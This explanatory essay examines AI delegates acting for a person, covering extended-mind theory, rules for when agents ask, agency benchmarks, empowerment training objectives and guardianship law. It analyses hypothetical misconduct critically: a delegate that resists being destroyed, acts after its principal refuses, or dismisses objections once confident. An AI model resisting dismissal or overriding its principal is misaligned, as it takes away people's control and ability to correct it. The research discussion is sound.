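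Companies that develop delegates also have an interest in whether a delegate counts as part of its user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that if people see a system as an extension of its user, the user plausibly remains responsible, which may reduce the developer's responsibility. If Ruth's delegate bought the wrong insurance, the delegate's developer could say that Ruth had bought it.

### The delegate is copied

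Suppose the company runs two copies of Ruth's delegate to get through a busy week. Copying a memory causes little difficulty. If Otto photocopied his notebook, the original and the copy would both contain the museum's address, and Clark allows that two people could share access to the same memories.

But the copies of the delegate can also act. One accepts the hospital job while the other signs a new contract with the depot, and Ruth has to choose which contract to break. If each copy is part of Ruth's deciding mind, she has decided both to leave and to stay. People often want incompatible things, but they usually have to choose between them before they sign anything. The copies look more like two assistants who acted without consulting each other.

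Better software could make the copies coordinate, but a good office manager could do the same for a client's staff without making them part of the client. At the end of the week, the company merges the copies' records and deletes one copy. Ruth has lost nothing, which would be odd if the deleted copy had been part of her.

### The supplier alters the delegate

Suppose the company changes the delegate's record one night to show that Ruth likes expensive flights. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that a tamperer had written in his notebook, but leave the question open. They do say that if Otto had mistakenly written 51st Street, he would believe the museum was there. He would discover his mistake when he arrived.

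Wishes are harder to correct in this way. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires. If the delegate's record is similarly part of what Ruth wants, the company has changed her wishes rather than falsified them, and no street sign will show that the new ones are wrong. Requiring past endorsement avoids this conclusion, because she never accepted the change. Relying on trust alone doesn't avoid it, because the delegate stops being part of her if she notices and becomes suspicious, but remains part of her if the company fools her completely.

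If the delegate were part of Ruth's mind, her complaint would at least be more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* examines what their thesis implies for the right to mental integrity, which might then cover devices outside the skull. On this reasoning, the secret change would be closer to tampering with her brain than to editing a customer file. But then even a security update might need the kind of consent a surgeon has to get.

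Ruth can object without settling whether a delegate is part of the person it serves. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system only supports a person's reasoning and isn't part of it, anyone who systematically disrupts that reasoning owes a justification proportionate to what they cut off. A company that altered a blind man's cane would wrong him whether or not the cane was part of his body.

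### The delegate does most of the thinking

Otto does nearly all the thinking, and his notebook stores the results. Clark has argued that thinking can extend beyond the body but remains centred on the organism, with the brain as its core and currently most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this view with the possibility of "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre and people are among the resources it uses.

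Ruth's delegate might fit that description. It plans, compares and negotiates, and it asks Ruth when it needs to know her tastes. She is reliably available and easy to consult, and the delegate may accept her answers without checking them. If these conditions make a notebook part of Otto, they could make Ruth part of the delegate. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* considers whether AI might let people act as if they were more intelligent without raising their natural intelligence. Similarly, someone who saw only Ruth's growing pension might think she was a brilliant investor, though she had told the delegate little more than her age and that she disliked risk.

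Ruth and her delegate could also be described as partners. *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* argues that minds extend to other people when they pursue goals together, without forming a group mind. If Ruth and her delegate planned a holiday this way, the plan would belong to them jointly. That arrangement may be attractive, but the delegate would be a second party who helped to decide.

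A delegate can do more of the thinking than the person it serves without being in charge. Ruth could think for one minute about whether to leave the depot and let the delegate spend a thousand hours finding a job, and the decision to leave would still be hers. Whether she can stop the delegate by saying no matters more. Clark's theory has trouble explaining why, because Clark rejects the idea that the self is an inner controller with the final say. In Clark's view, that idea would reduce the mind to a small part of the brain and leave out the memories that guide it.

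Clark may be right about brains, but the argument is risky when part of the supposed self is a company's software. Suppose Ruth refuses the hospital job and the delegate accepts it anyway. If the two are one person and neither has the final say, the delegate's acceptance is no different from Ruth overcoming a moment of doubt, and the company could record that she changed her mind.

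## Designing when a delegate asks and how it presents choices

Ruth can stop her delegate by saying no only if she hears about a decision in time. The delegate therefore needs a rule for when to ask, and the standard one weighs the harm that a question could prevent against the trouble of answering it. If p is the chance that the delegate has misjudged what she wants, L is the loss if it has, and c is the cost of interrupting her, the delegate asks when

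p × L > c

Suppose the chance of a mistake is 5% and an interruption costs Ruth $2 worth of time and attention. If a mistake would lose her $400, the expected loss is $20, so the delegate asks. If a mistake would lose her $20, the expected loss is $1, so the delegate goes ahead without asking. It asks whenever a mistake would lose her more than $40.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) extends this reasoning to an agent that is missing a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. Before it has asked, another search is worthwhile if it costs less than

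q × (η + w/a)

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of getting an answer from the person, 1/a is how long the answer usually takes, and w is the cost of each period of waiting. Suppose a question costs $2, Ruth usually replies after three hours, and each hour's delay costs $1. It is then worth spending up to 50 cents on a search with a 10% chance of success. If the chance drops to 4% after several failures, the limit falls to 20 cents, and asking may be the better choice. When questions cost very little, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

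### What the standard rule leaves out

Both calculations treat Ruth as a source of information, and a better delegate needs less information from her. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.01%, the delegate asks only when more than $20,000 is at stake. As the chance approaches zero, the delegate stops asking. It could then follow the rule correctly and still choose her job, her surgeon and her mother's care home without asking her.

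A rule that protects agency must also count the value of making the decision oneself. If v is that value, the delegate asks when

p × L + v > c

Even a delegate that never makes mistakes would then ask whenever v exceeds c. Ruth might set v at zero for her electricity bill and at $5,000 for whether her mother moves in with her.

She has to set v herself, because a delegate left to estimate it might conclude that she would rather not be bothered. She gets this value only if she actually makes the decision. Approving something she hasn't read adds nothing, and fifty questions in one evening may leave her too little attention to consider each one. Designers therefore have to consider how a delegate asks as well as when.

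### Asking when software detects a risk

The standard rule also relies on the delegate's own estimate of its mistakes, so a delegate that is confidently wrong will not ask. One alternative is to have a separate model watch for a particular kind of risk and return control to the person when it finds one. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people in the United States. Participants supplied real details about themselves, including some they wanted to keep private. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The agent needed approval for every message in one version, for none in another, and in the third only when a second model detected something sensitive.

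People whose agent asked only about risky messages felt more in control than people who approved everything, although they had less control. They also worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more. Approving everything and approving nothing produced similar levels of worry and trust.

About 68% of people with the selective agent correctly identified leaks of private information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. With about 150 people in each group, these gaps could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that selective asking feels good than that it makes people more alert. The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 messages that contained sensitive information, about one leak in six. The selective agent sent such messages without asking.

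### Acting only on precedent

A delegate can also use the person's past decisions to decide when to ask. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, built a system called ARIEL that rules on requests for personal data only if an earlier decision entails the answer. In their example, if a user has shared their full Social Security number with a bank to open an account, it follows that they would share part of the number with the same bank for the same purpose.

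In ARIEL, a language model first ranks kinds of data by sensitivity, recipients by how far the person trusts them, and purposes by how well they justify sharing. It bases these rankings on the person's past decisions and fills the gaps with general social norms. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one respect. It applies a past approval if the new request ranks as no riskier, and a past refusal if the new request ranks as no safer. If precedents conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. If they tie or none applies, the agent asks the person.

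Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, using 60 of each person's answers to predict ten others. They measured F1, which is high only if the agent approves most of what the person would approve and little that the person would refuse. On the survey about student data, ARIEL with GPT-5 scored 84.8%. GPT-5 alone, given the same 60 answers and the option to decline to judge, scored 74.4%, so ARIEL closed 40.6% of the gap to a perfect score.

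Most of this gain came from ARIEL being much better at recognising hard cases and leaving them to the user. ARIEL ruled on only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while GPT-5 alone ruled on 2,961. On the 1,603 that ARIEL accepted, GPT-5 scored 82.0% just by reading the past answers, only slightly below ARIEL.

It would also ask a lot of questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARIEL sent 24% of requests back to the user in one survey and 44% in the other. At those rates, Ruth would get between 480 and 890 questions a day about her 2,000 decisions, though the number should fall as her answers accumulate. Her careless answers would accumulate too, and a single request she approved without reading could be used to justify hundreds of later approvals. In a sample of 20 of ARIEL's errors, ten came from faulty rankings, such as a guess about how much someone trusted a housemate who appeared only once in their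 record, and five came from people contradicting themselves. ARIEL also can't detect that someone has changed their mind.

### Plans, reserved decisions and delays

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which is one reason to have people approve plans instead of steps. A long task may still need checks along the way. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, about 40% of tasks will contain an error, and an early error can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how people confirm an agent's work, diagnose a fault, correct it and redo what followed. It then places checks where they should save the most time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. But a model that minimises time will schedule fewer checks as agents improve, which is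 also the flaw in the standard rule.

Ruth can protect the choices she values by reserving them, without having to say how much each one matters to her. The delegate must leave reserved decisions to her however sure it is of her answer, though it could still settle one by accident while preparing it. Suppose she reserves the choice of where her family lives. If the delegate accepts a school place for her son across the city and gives up her parking space, she may have only one sensible option left. She should therefore also reserve any step that would rule out an option. She doesn't need to reserve many decisions, since even one a week would have her making about 50 considered choices a year.

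For other important matters, the delegate could announce what it intends to do and wait three days before acting. The action goes ahead unless Ruth objects, whereas ordinary approval requires her to say yes. This suits actions that would be harmful to miss, such as renewing her home insurance. But if she opens only one notice in ten, the other nine actions go ahead without her review, and the log will record only that she never objected. The delay is more useful if someone else also gets the notice. Her sister might see that the delegate is about to sell the car and know why Ruth would want to keep it.

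### Having the person answer first

People defer more to an AI system's answer when they see it first, so a delegate could ask for Ruth's view before giving its own. Before showing her a pension fund, it could ask her to write down which would trouble her more, a bad year for her investments now or too little money at 85.

This is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. However, people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or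 cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues then tried the method on AI plans. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often, significantly less than the what-if group but not significantly less than people who did neither exercise. In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no exercise. The coding in that analysis may be reversed, because the results also show flawed drafts as easier to judge than sound ones. Either way, the trial doesn't establish that the exercise is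 better than no exercise.

The exercises did not significantly increase people's overall mental effort. People rated the double exercise most helpful, although it did not produce the best judgements. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had disliked what worked best, so a company that chose its prompts by user satisfaction could easily choose the wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues' participants saw the plan before doing any exercise, so the trial tested a guided second look and can't show whether Ruth would judge better if she answered first.

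### Real alternatives

A delegate can also offer several options instead of one proposal. Suppose it finds Ruth three mortgages. One costs $1,180 a month, but the rate may rise. Another costs $1,240, fixed for ten years. The third costs $1,210 for now and lets her repay early without a fee. Each has an advantage that the others lack, so her choice depends on what matters to her. If the delegate had instead shown the first loan beside two that cost more and were no better in any respect, she would have had no real choice.

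Current models often fail to set out trade-offs. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in simulated conversations of up to six turns. On measures of whether a model gives people the context and trade-offs they need to judge for themselves, the models showed the desired behaviour in 47.1% of conversations.

In another conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable but stagnant job against an offer in a more expensive place, far from family and friends. The model first suggested a way to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, it said it had sounded too certain and returned to the trade-offs. A friend might be just as blunt with someone who insisted on an answer, but a delegate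 with access to Ruth's email could turn the job down before she had a chance to challenge the advice.

### Scoring support for agency

Developers need a way to find out whether a design helps. In *HumanAgencyBench* (September 2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues tested 25 language models on six behaviours they consider supportive of agency.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average score |
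|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of money or another ordinary benefit | Accepting that value and acting on it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | Correcting it without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
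| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | Giving background and asking guiding questions | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the model's limits | 33.0% |

One language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another scores each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault, with a minimum of zero. In the learning tests, for instance, a reply loses seven points for giving the full answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions. The model's scores agreed moderately well with the average of human raters' scores, and better than individual raters agreed with one another.

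Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. The tests used odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, so that models' rules about harmful requests would not affect the results. For example, if a user wants flat 252 because its number is a palindrome, a model loses points for steering them towards flat 253, even though it is cheaper. This differs from manipulation in the ordinary sense, since a good adviser would at least mention the price. But it is still a bad sign for a delegate, because Ruth may have wishes that look just as pointless to other people.

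xAI's models had nearly the opposite profile. They did worst on deferring decisions and maintaining social boundaries, the two behaviours that most require resisting the user, and well on the other four. A readiness to push back evidently helps with some behaviours and hurts with others, so a single total can hide what matters. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

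On the 40 ImpactBench measures adapted from HumanAgencyBench, the ten newer models showed 72.7% of the supportive behaviours and avoided 45.8% of the harmful ones. These figures can't be used to measure progress since 2025, because ImpactBench marks whole conversations as pass or fail instead of deducting points from a single reply, as HumanAgencyBench does. ImpactBench's simulated users also pressed the models hard, so ordinary conversations probably go better. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that anyone became more autonomous.

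To find that out, researchers would have to follow people over time. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, propose eight things to measure:

- whether people keep meaningful control over their goals and actions
- whether they can correct the agent's records and inferences, and how long a correction takes
- whether they can explain a recommendation, its risks and the alternatives
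- how well they do without the agent after a period of using it
- whether they try fewer things alone or become distressed when it is unavailable
- whether they can pause or undo what it has done
- whether it stays within the limits they set
- whether it supports their relationships with other people or replaces them

Ding and colleagues would compare people who have an agent with people who don't, and agents that act directly with agents that ask first. They would count a severe failure, such as an irreversible action without consent, against an agent even if its average was good. They report no data, and some of the measures depend on a view of what agency requires. For example, if Ruth can no longer compare pension funds unaided, she does worse on the fourth measure, but Valdman would see no loss. The third measure is harder to dismiss, because someone who can't name the alternatives to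 a decision probably didn't make it.

### When the principal cannot follow the reasoning

People in these experiments could understand the messages, plans and drafts they were shown. But if Ruth's delegate reasons far better than she does, a design is useful only when she can still make the judgement it requires.

| Design | What Ruth has to judge | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking when error × loss exceeds the cost | Whether the delegate has made a mistake | No, because it almost never asks |
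| Asking when software detects a risk | Whether a flagged action is acceptable | Yes for risks she can recognise, such as revealing a secret |
| Acting on precedent | Whether the new case is like the old one | Yes, if the comparison is simple enough to read |
| Approving plans | Whether the aims suit her and the steps will achieve them | For the aims only |
| Reserved decisions | What she wants | Yes, if the facts she gets are honest |
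| Delay with a veto | Whether there is a reason to object | Poorly, unless someone else can spot one |
| Answering first | What she wants, before she sees a proposal | Yes for aims, but not for technical questions |
| Real alternatives | Which trade-off she prefers | Yes, if someone else checks the options |

Reserving certain decisions for the principal is the most reliable design, because a delegate's skill is no reason for it to stop asking about them. It works better when combined with other designs. Ruth could state her aims and then see several real alternatives before hearing the delegate's recommendation. She could choose between a fixed payment and the freedom to repay early without following the delegate's calculations.

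Ruth would still depend on the delegate for the list of options and their wording. A delegate that predicts her choices well could present three honest options in a way that steers her to the one it favours. A second delegate from another company could search for good options that the first had left out, though the two might share the same blind spots. Ruth could also have other software shuffle the options. If she picked the first of three shuffled options 60 times out of 100, instead of about 33, the order would be determining many of her choices. Shuffling would not reveal slanted wording, so developers would also have to train the delegate not to choose words for their effect on her answer.

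## Training a delegate to keep its principal's options open

Even a delegate that never chose its words to steer Ruth might gradually leave her with less to decide. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this can happen even if an AI system tells the truth, never coerces anyone and serves what people intend. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in future and the means to achieve them. A system that seeks only a person's approval has no incentive to protect their agency, and simplifying what they want may be an easier way to win approval than serving complicated wishes. Ruth might not notice the loss, because people can feel in control when they aren't.

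### Four equally good actions

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the first simulation, one action always gives 1 point, another gives 4 points a quarter of the time, a third gives 10 points a tenth of the time, and the last gives 100 points one time in a hundred. All four average 1 point, and the person picks each equally often. An AI that watched 10,000 choices, giving most weight to recent results, ranked the actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. It therefore favored some actions over others, although the person didn't. This is a flaw in a simple learning rule, and a more capable delegate could work out that the actions are equally good.

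In the second simulation, the values of the four actions drift at random, and the person keeps using all of them. The third adds an AI that recommends whichever action it expects the person to value most, and each recommendation slightly raises that action's value. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet the person ends up choosing one action nearly every time.

Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing in the same direction. Over 10,000 steps, it adds up to 10,000 times a single nudge, while random pushes typically leave a net change of about 100 times a single push. The AI's total influence could therefore reach about half that of the random influences.

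The result depends on the assumption that recommending an action makes the simulated person value it more, and that the person never gets bored or resents the advice. If recommendations don't change what the person values, the variety of the second simulation returns. The person also earns more in the third simulation, so anyone who judged the AI by the person's satisfaction would call it a success.

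When the AI used only the person's starting values, the narrowing was weaker but still happened. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift each value preserved more of the variety. As a general remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring agency separately from approval. Their score adds up the value f of each goal g open to a person, but gives less weight to any goal that has lost value:

K = Σ Uᵢ × f(gᵢ)

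U is 1 for a goal that has kept or gained value, and a penalty factor ζ for one that has lost value. Suppose Ruth has three goals worth 5 points each, and a promotion would raise one to 12 but cut the others to 2. The unweighted total rises from 15 to 16. If ζ is 0.5, K falls from 15 to 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, so the promotion counts as a loss. But someone has to list and score Ruth's goals, and Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly make these evaluations. Ruth would therefore rely on her delegate to judge whether it was taking too much from her.

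### Counting options in bits

A measure called empowerment avoids the list of goals by counting how many distinguishable future states a person can bring about by their own actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it with the mathematics of communication, treating actions as signals sent and the resulting states as signals received:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

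I(A; S) is the mutual information between the actions A and the states S. H(S) is the uncertainty about which state will follow, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions. If Ruth can reliably reach four states, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and if she can reliably reach eight, it is 3 bits. If the eight states are split into four pairs and she can choose only the pair, with an equal chance of ending up in either state, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

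*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this maximum, which it calls potential empowerment, from effective empowerment, which depends on how someone actually behaves. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down, and exercises it by taking different trails. If Ruth can approve or refuse a proposal, and her answer settles the outcome, she has 1 bit of potential empowerment. If she always approves, her effective empowerment is zero, even if she reads every proposal carefully and finds them all good, so the measure can't distinguish careful approval from automatic approval.

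If each action led to its own outcome, the simulated person who settled on one action would keep 2 bits of potential empowerment throughout, because the other three actions remained available, but their effective empowerment would fall from 2 bits towards zero. A delegate trained only to protect potential empowerment could therefore cause the narrowing that worries Mitelut and colleagues without losing any reward.

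### Helping without guessing the goal

Empowerment is hard to calculate outside very simple settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate the effective version by contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Here each real pair joins a situation to a state that came later. The model learns one score that takes account of the person's action and another that ignores it. Apart from a constant, the difference between the scores estimates

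log₂ [P(later state | situation, person's action) ÷ P(later state | situation)]

If Ruth's action raises the chance of a later state from 10% to 40%, a fourfold increase, the action scores 2 bits. Reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for keeping the average score high over time, and the reward doesn't depend on a guess about what she wants.

Myers and colleagues tested the method with simulated people. In one test, an assistant could move blocks out of someone's way on a grid. The method did as well as an older empowerment method when there were two blocks, and clearly better when there were more. They also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare food together. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

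| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's goal | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The rivals were easy to beat, since neither did much better than an assistant acting at random and both sometimes did far worse. The new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees people a higher minimum average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that people's possible goals cover all states evenly. Ruth's goals are far from evenly spread, because she cares about her son's asthma and not about the position of every object in her flat.

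Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, bring the idea to programming. When the next stretch of code is predictable, a programmer who types it exerts little influence on what follows. Their assistant, Empower, therefore learns to complete predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice. For each training example, it learns from the longest continuation that satisfies

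−log₂ P(continuation | code so far) < η

A language model estimates the probability P from the code, without access to the problem the programmer is solving. Training used 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution by an AI model, and needed no human ratings.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 problems with AI models playing the programmer. With a Gemma model in that role and a small Llama model as the assistant, Empower led to correct programs 17.6% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The alternatives included the untrained assistant and versions trained to continue the code for a fixed or random length.

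They then asked 18 people to work on a problem for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the untrained model, limited to short suggestions.

| Measure | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
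| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The difference in preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but people may simply have liked shorter and less frequent suggestions. The study did not measure whether they made more of the important decisions. It also used a loose threshold, with η set to 4, which allowed any continuation that was more than about 6% likely. In the simulations η was 0.32, which required a likelihood of at least about 80%.

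Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could likewise take any action a person would predictably take. This would work for Ruth's electricity bill. But her delegate might be 99% sure how she would vote on the cooperative's garden and unsure which biscuits she would buy, so it would cast the vote and ask about the biscuits. The predictability of a decision doesn't show how much it matters to her. Under this rule, a delegate that could predict her perfectly would leave her no choices.

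### Options that do not help

In 2026, Ji and colleagues examined whether empowerment helps people achieve what they want. They prove that it guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown goal if the number of states is finite and no kind of goal is more likely than another. If some kinds are more likely, a highly empowered position may give no advantage.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which an assistant that maximised empowerment would give a person useless influence. The person has four possible goals and three steps. One interface blocks all four goals but lets them flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step. It allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. Another interface lets them reach any one goal at any one step, or none.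 It allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so the assistant would choose the switches.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore count achievable goals instead of states. They measure a person's power as

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the chance, discounted for delay, that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it. ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. At that value, four certain goals give 2 bits, but four goals with even odds give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

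This measure can fall as options are added, because people make more mistakes with long menus. Suppose Ruth is about seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular alternative. With six options, she picks the one she wants about 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With 20 options, she picks it 28% of the time and has 0.65 bits. A delegate using this measure would show her about six. This accounts for her mistakes, but a long menu can also take effort and cause regret even when she chooses well.

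Commitments are a harder problem, because people often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. Suppose Ruth could live in any of eight places next year, but only two would be suitable if her mother moved in. Her empowerment would fall from 3 bits to 1, so the delegate would have a reason to delay the move. Living with her mother could also open other possibilities, such as looking after her every day. Whether these outweigh the lost places depends on which states or goals the designer counts, and Ruth may want to make the commitment even if they don't. On Raz's account, such commitments are part of how people shape their lives.

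A delegate might also resist being dismissed. Heitzig and Potham calculate that an AI using their measure would usually let a person pause it but disable any means of destroying it, because permanently losing its help would reduce the person's power. Such a delegate would, for Ruth's own good, prevent her from getting rid of it, and so become the kindly master that Pettit warns about.

Counting options also doesn't show where Ruth's wishes came from. If her delegate secretly fed her stories about burnout until she wanted to leave the depot, she could still reach as many jobs as before. Potential empowerment neither rewards nor penalises this influence, whereas a score based on her satisfaction rewards it. Effective empowerment could even reward a delegate for making her behave more erratically, because her actions would then vary more.

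### When one person's options shrink another's

A delegate that keeps Ruth's options open may close off other people's. For example, it could book the cooperative's guest room every weekend in case she wanted it, so her neighbours could never use it then. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulated user, assistant and bystander on a small grid with walls and boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left it with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. The table shows how often this happened. Each row covers 100 layouts.

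| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements looked like interference. The empowering assistant predicted that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it. The harm therefore depended heavily on the training objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more of it.

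Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander. In the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the bystander gained in 52% and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user achieved less. Heitzig and Potham go further and give the most weight to whoever has the least power. Under some settings, no gain for one person can make up for another's loss of their last real choice. This may be fair, but Ruth's delegate would sometimes put her neighbours first, which conflicts with Krier's proposal because it relies on delegates being loyal to their own principals.

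### Assistance games

An assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes Ruth's actual goals into account. As Ellis and colleagues describe it, a person and an AI act in a shared environment for the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is, so the AI has to learn it from the person's behaviour. The AI has a reason to ask Ruth before acting and to stop when she objects, because her responses contain information about the reward. It could also help her sell her flat or get married if it learned that she wanted to.

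That reason weakens as the delegate learns. Suppose a proposal is worth +10 to Ruth if it suits her and −10 if it doesn't, and refusing it is worth 0. If asking has no downside, the delegate can compare acting alone with letting her decide.

| Delegate's confidence that the proposal suits her | Acting alone | Asking, if she never errs | Asking, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
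| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If Ruth never errs, the benefit of asking her shrinks from 4 points to 0.1 as the delegate's confidence rises. If she errs 5% of the time, the delegate does better by acting alone once its confidence passes 95%. The standard rule for when to ask has the same weakness, because the delegate defers only while it expects Ruth to know something it doesn't. If the delegate is confident but wrong, it will also dismiss the objections that could have corrected it.

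Heitzig and Potham note that assistance games assume a true reward exists and that the AI can identify it. Ruth may not have decided what she wants, and her delegate may change what she wants while learning about it. As a middle course, they suggest that the AI start by weighting all goals equally and gradually give more weight to the goals the person seems to have. But if the delegate assigned a 99% probability to Ruth staying at the depot, closing off every other job would reduce its weighted total by only 1%. Developers could set a minimum weight for each goal, or make the delegate's confidence fade over time, so that it kept protecting choices she seemed unlikely to make.

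A count of options would be safer as a limit on what the delegate does on its own initiative than as something for it to maximise. The delegate could not close off other jobs because it expected Ruth to stay in her current one, but it would help if she chose to sell her flat, marry or dismiss the delegate. Ruth could then make commitments, and the delegate would not be rewarded for hoarding guest rooms. The limit would not stop the delegate from persuading her to give up the options herself, so its training would also need to limit how it influences her preferences.

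## Rules for helpers who know more than the people they serve

Training is one way to limit what a capable AI helper does with its advantage. For centuries, courts and legislatures have tried other ways to limit human helpers such as guardians, trustees and doctors. Some of their rules protect people who can't make a decision alone, and others protect people who can but know much less than their helper.

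### Guardianship and supported decisions

Under guardianship, a court finds that someone can't make certain decisions and appoints another person to make them. The guardian traditionally acts in the person's best interests, and the person may lose the legal power to sign a lease or refuse an operation. In supported decision-making, the person keeps that power and picks supporters, who collect information, explain the options and help communicate the choice.

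Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others" and obliges states to provide the support they need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence, and include regular review by an independent body. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must abolish guardianship and other forms of substituted decision-making, and that offering support alongside them is not enough.

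When significant efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. Suppose a stroke leaves Ruth's mother unable to communicate, and her doctors think a nursing home would be safest. Before the stroke, she turned down two nursing homes and told Ruth that she would rather risk a fall in her own kitchen. The best interpretation of her wishes is that she should go home with carers. The two standards differ less in England, where the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone judging a person's best interests to consider that person's past and present wishes.

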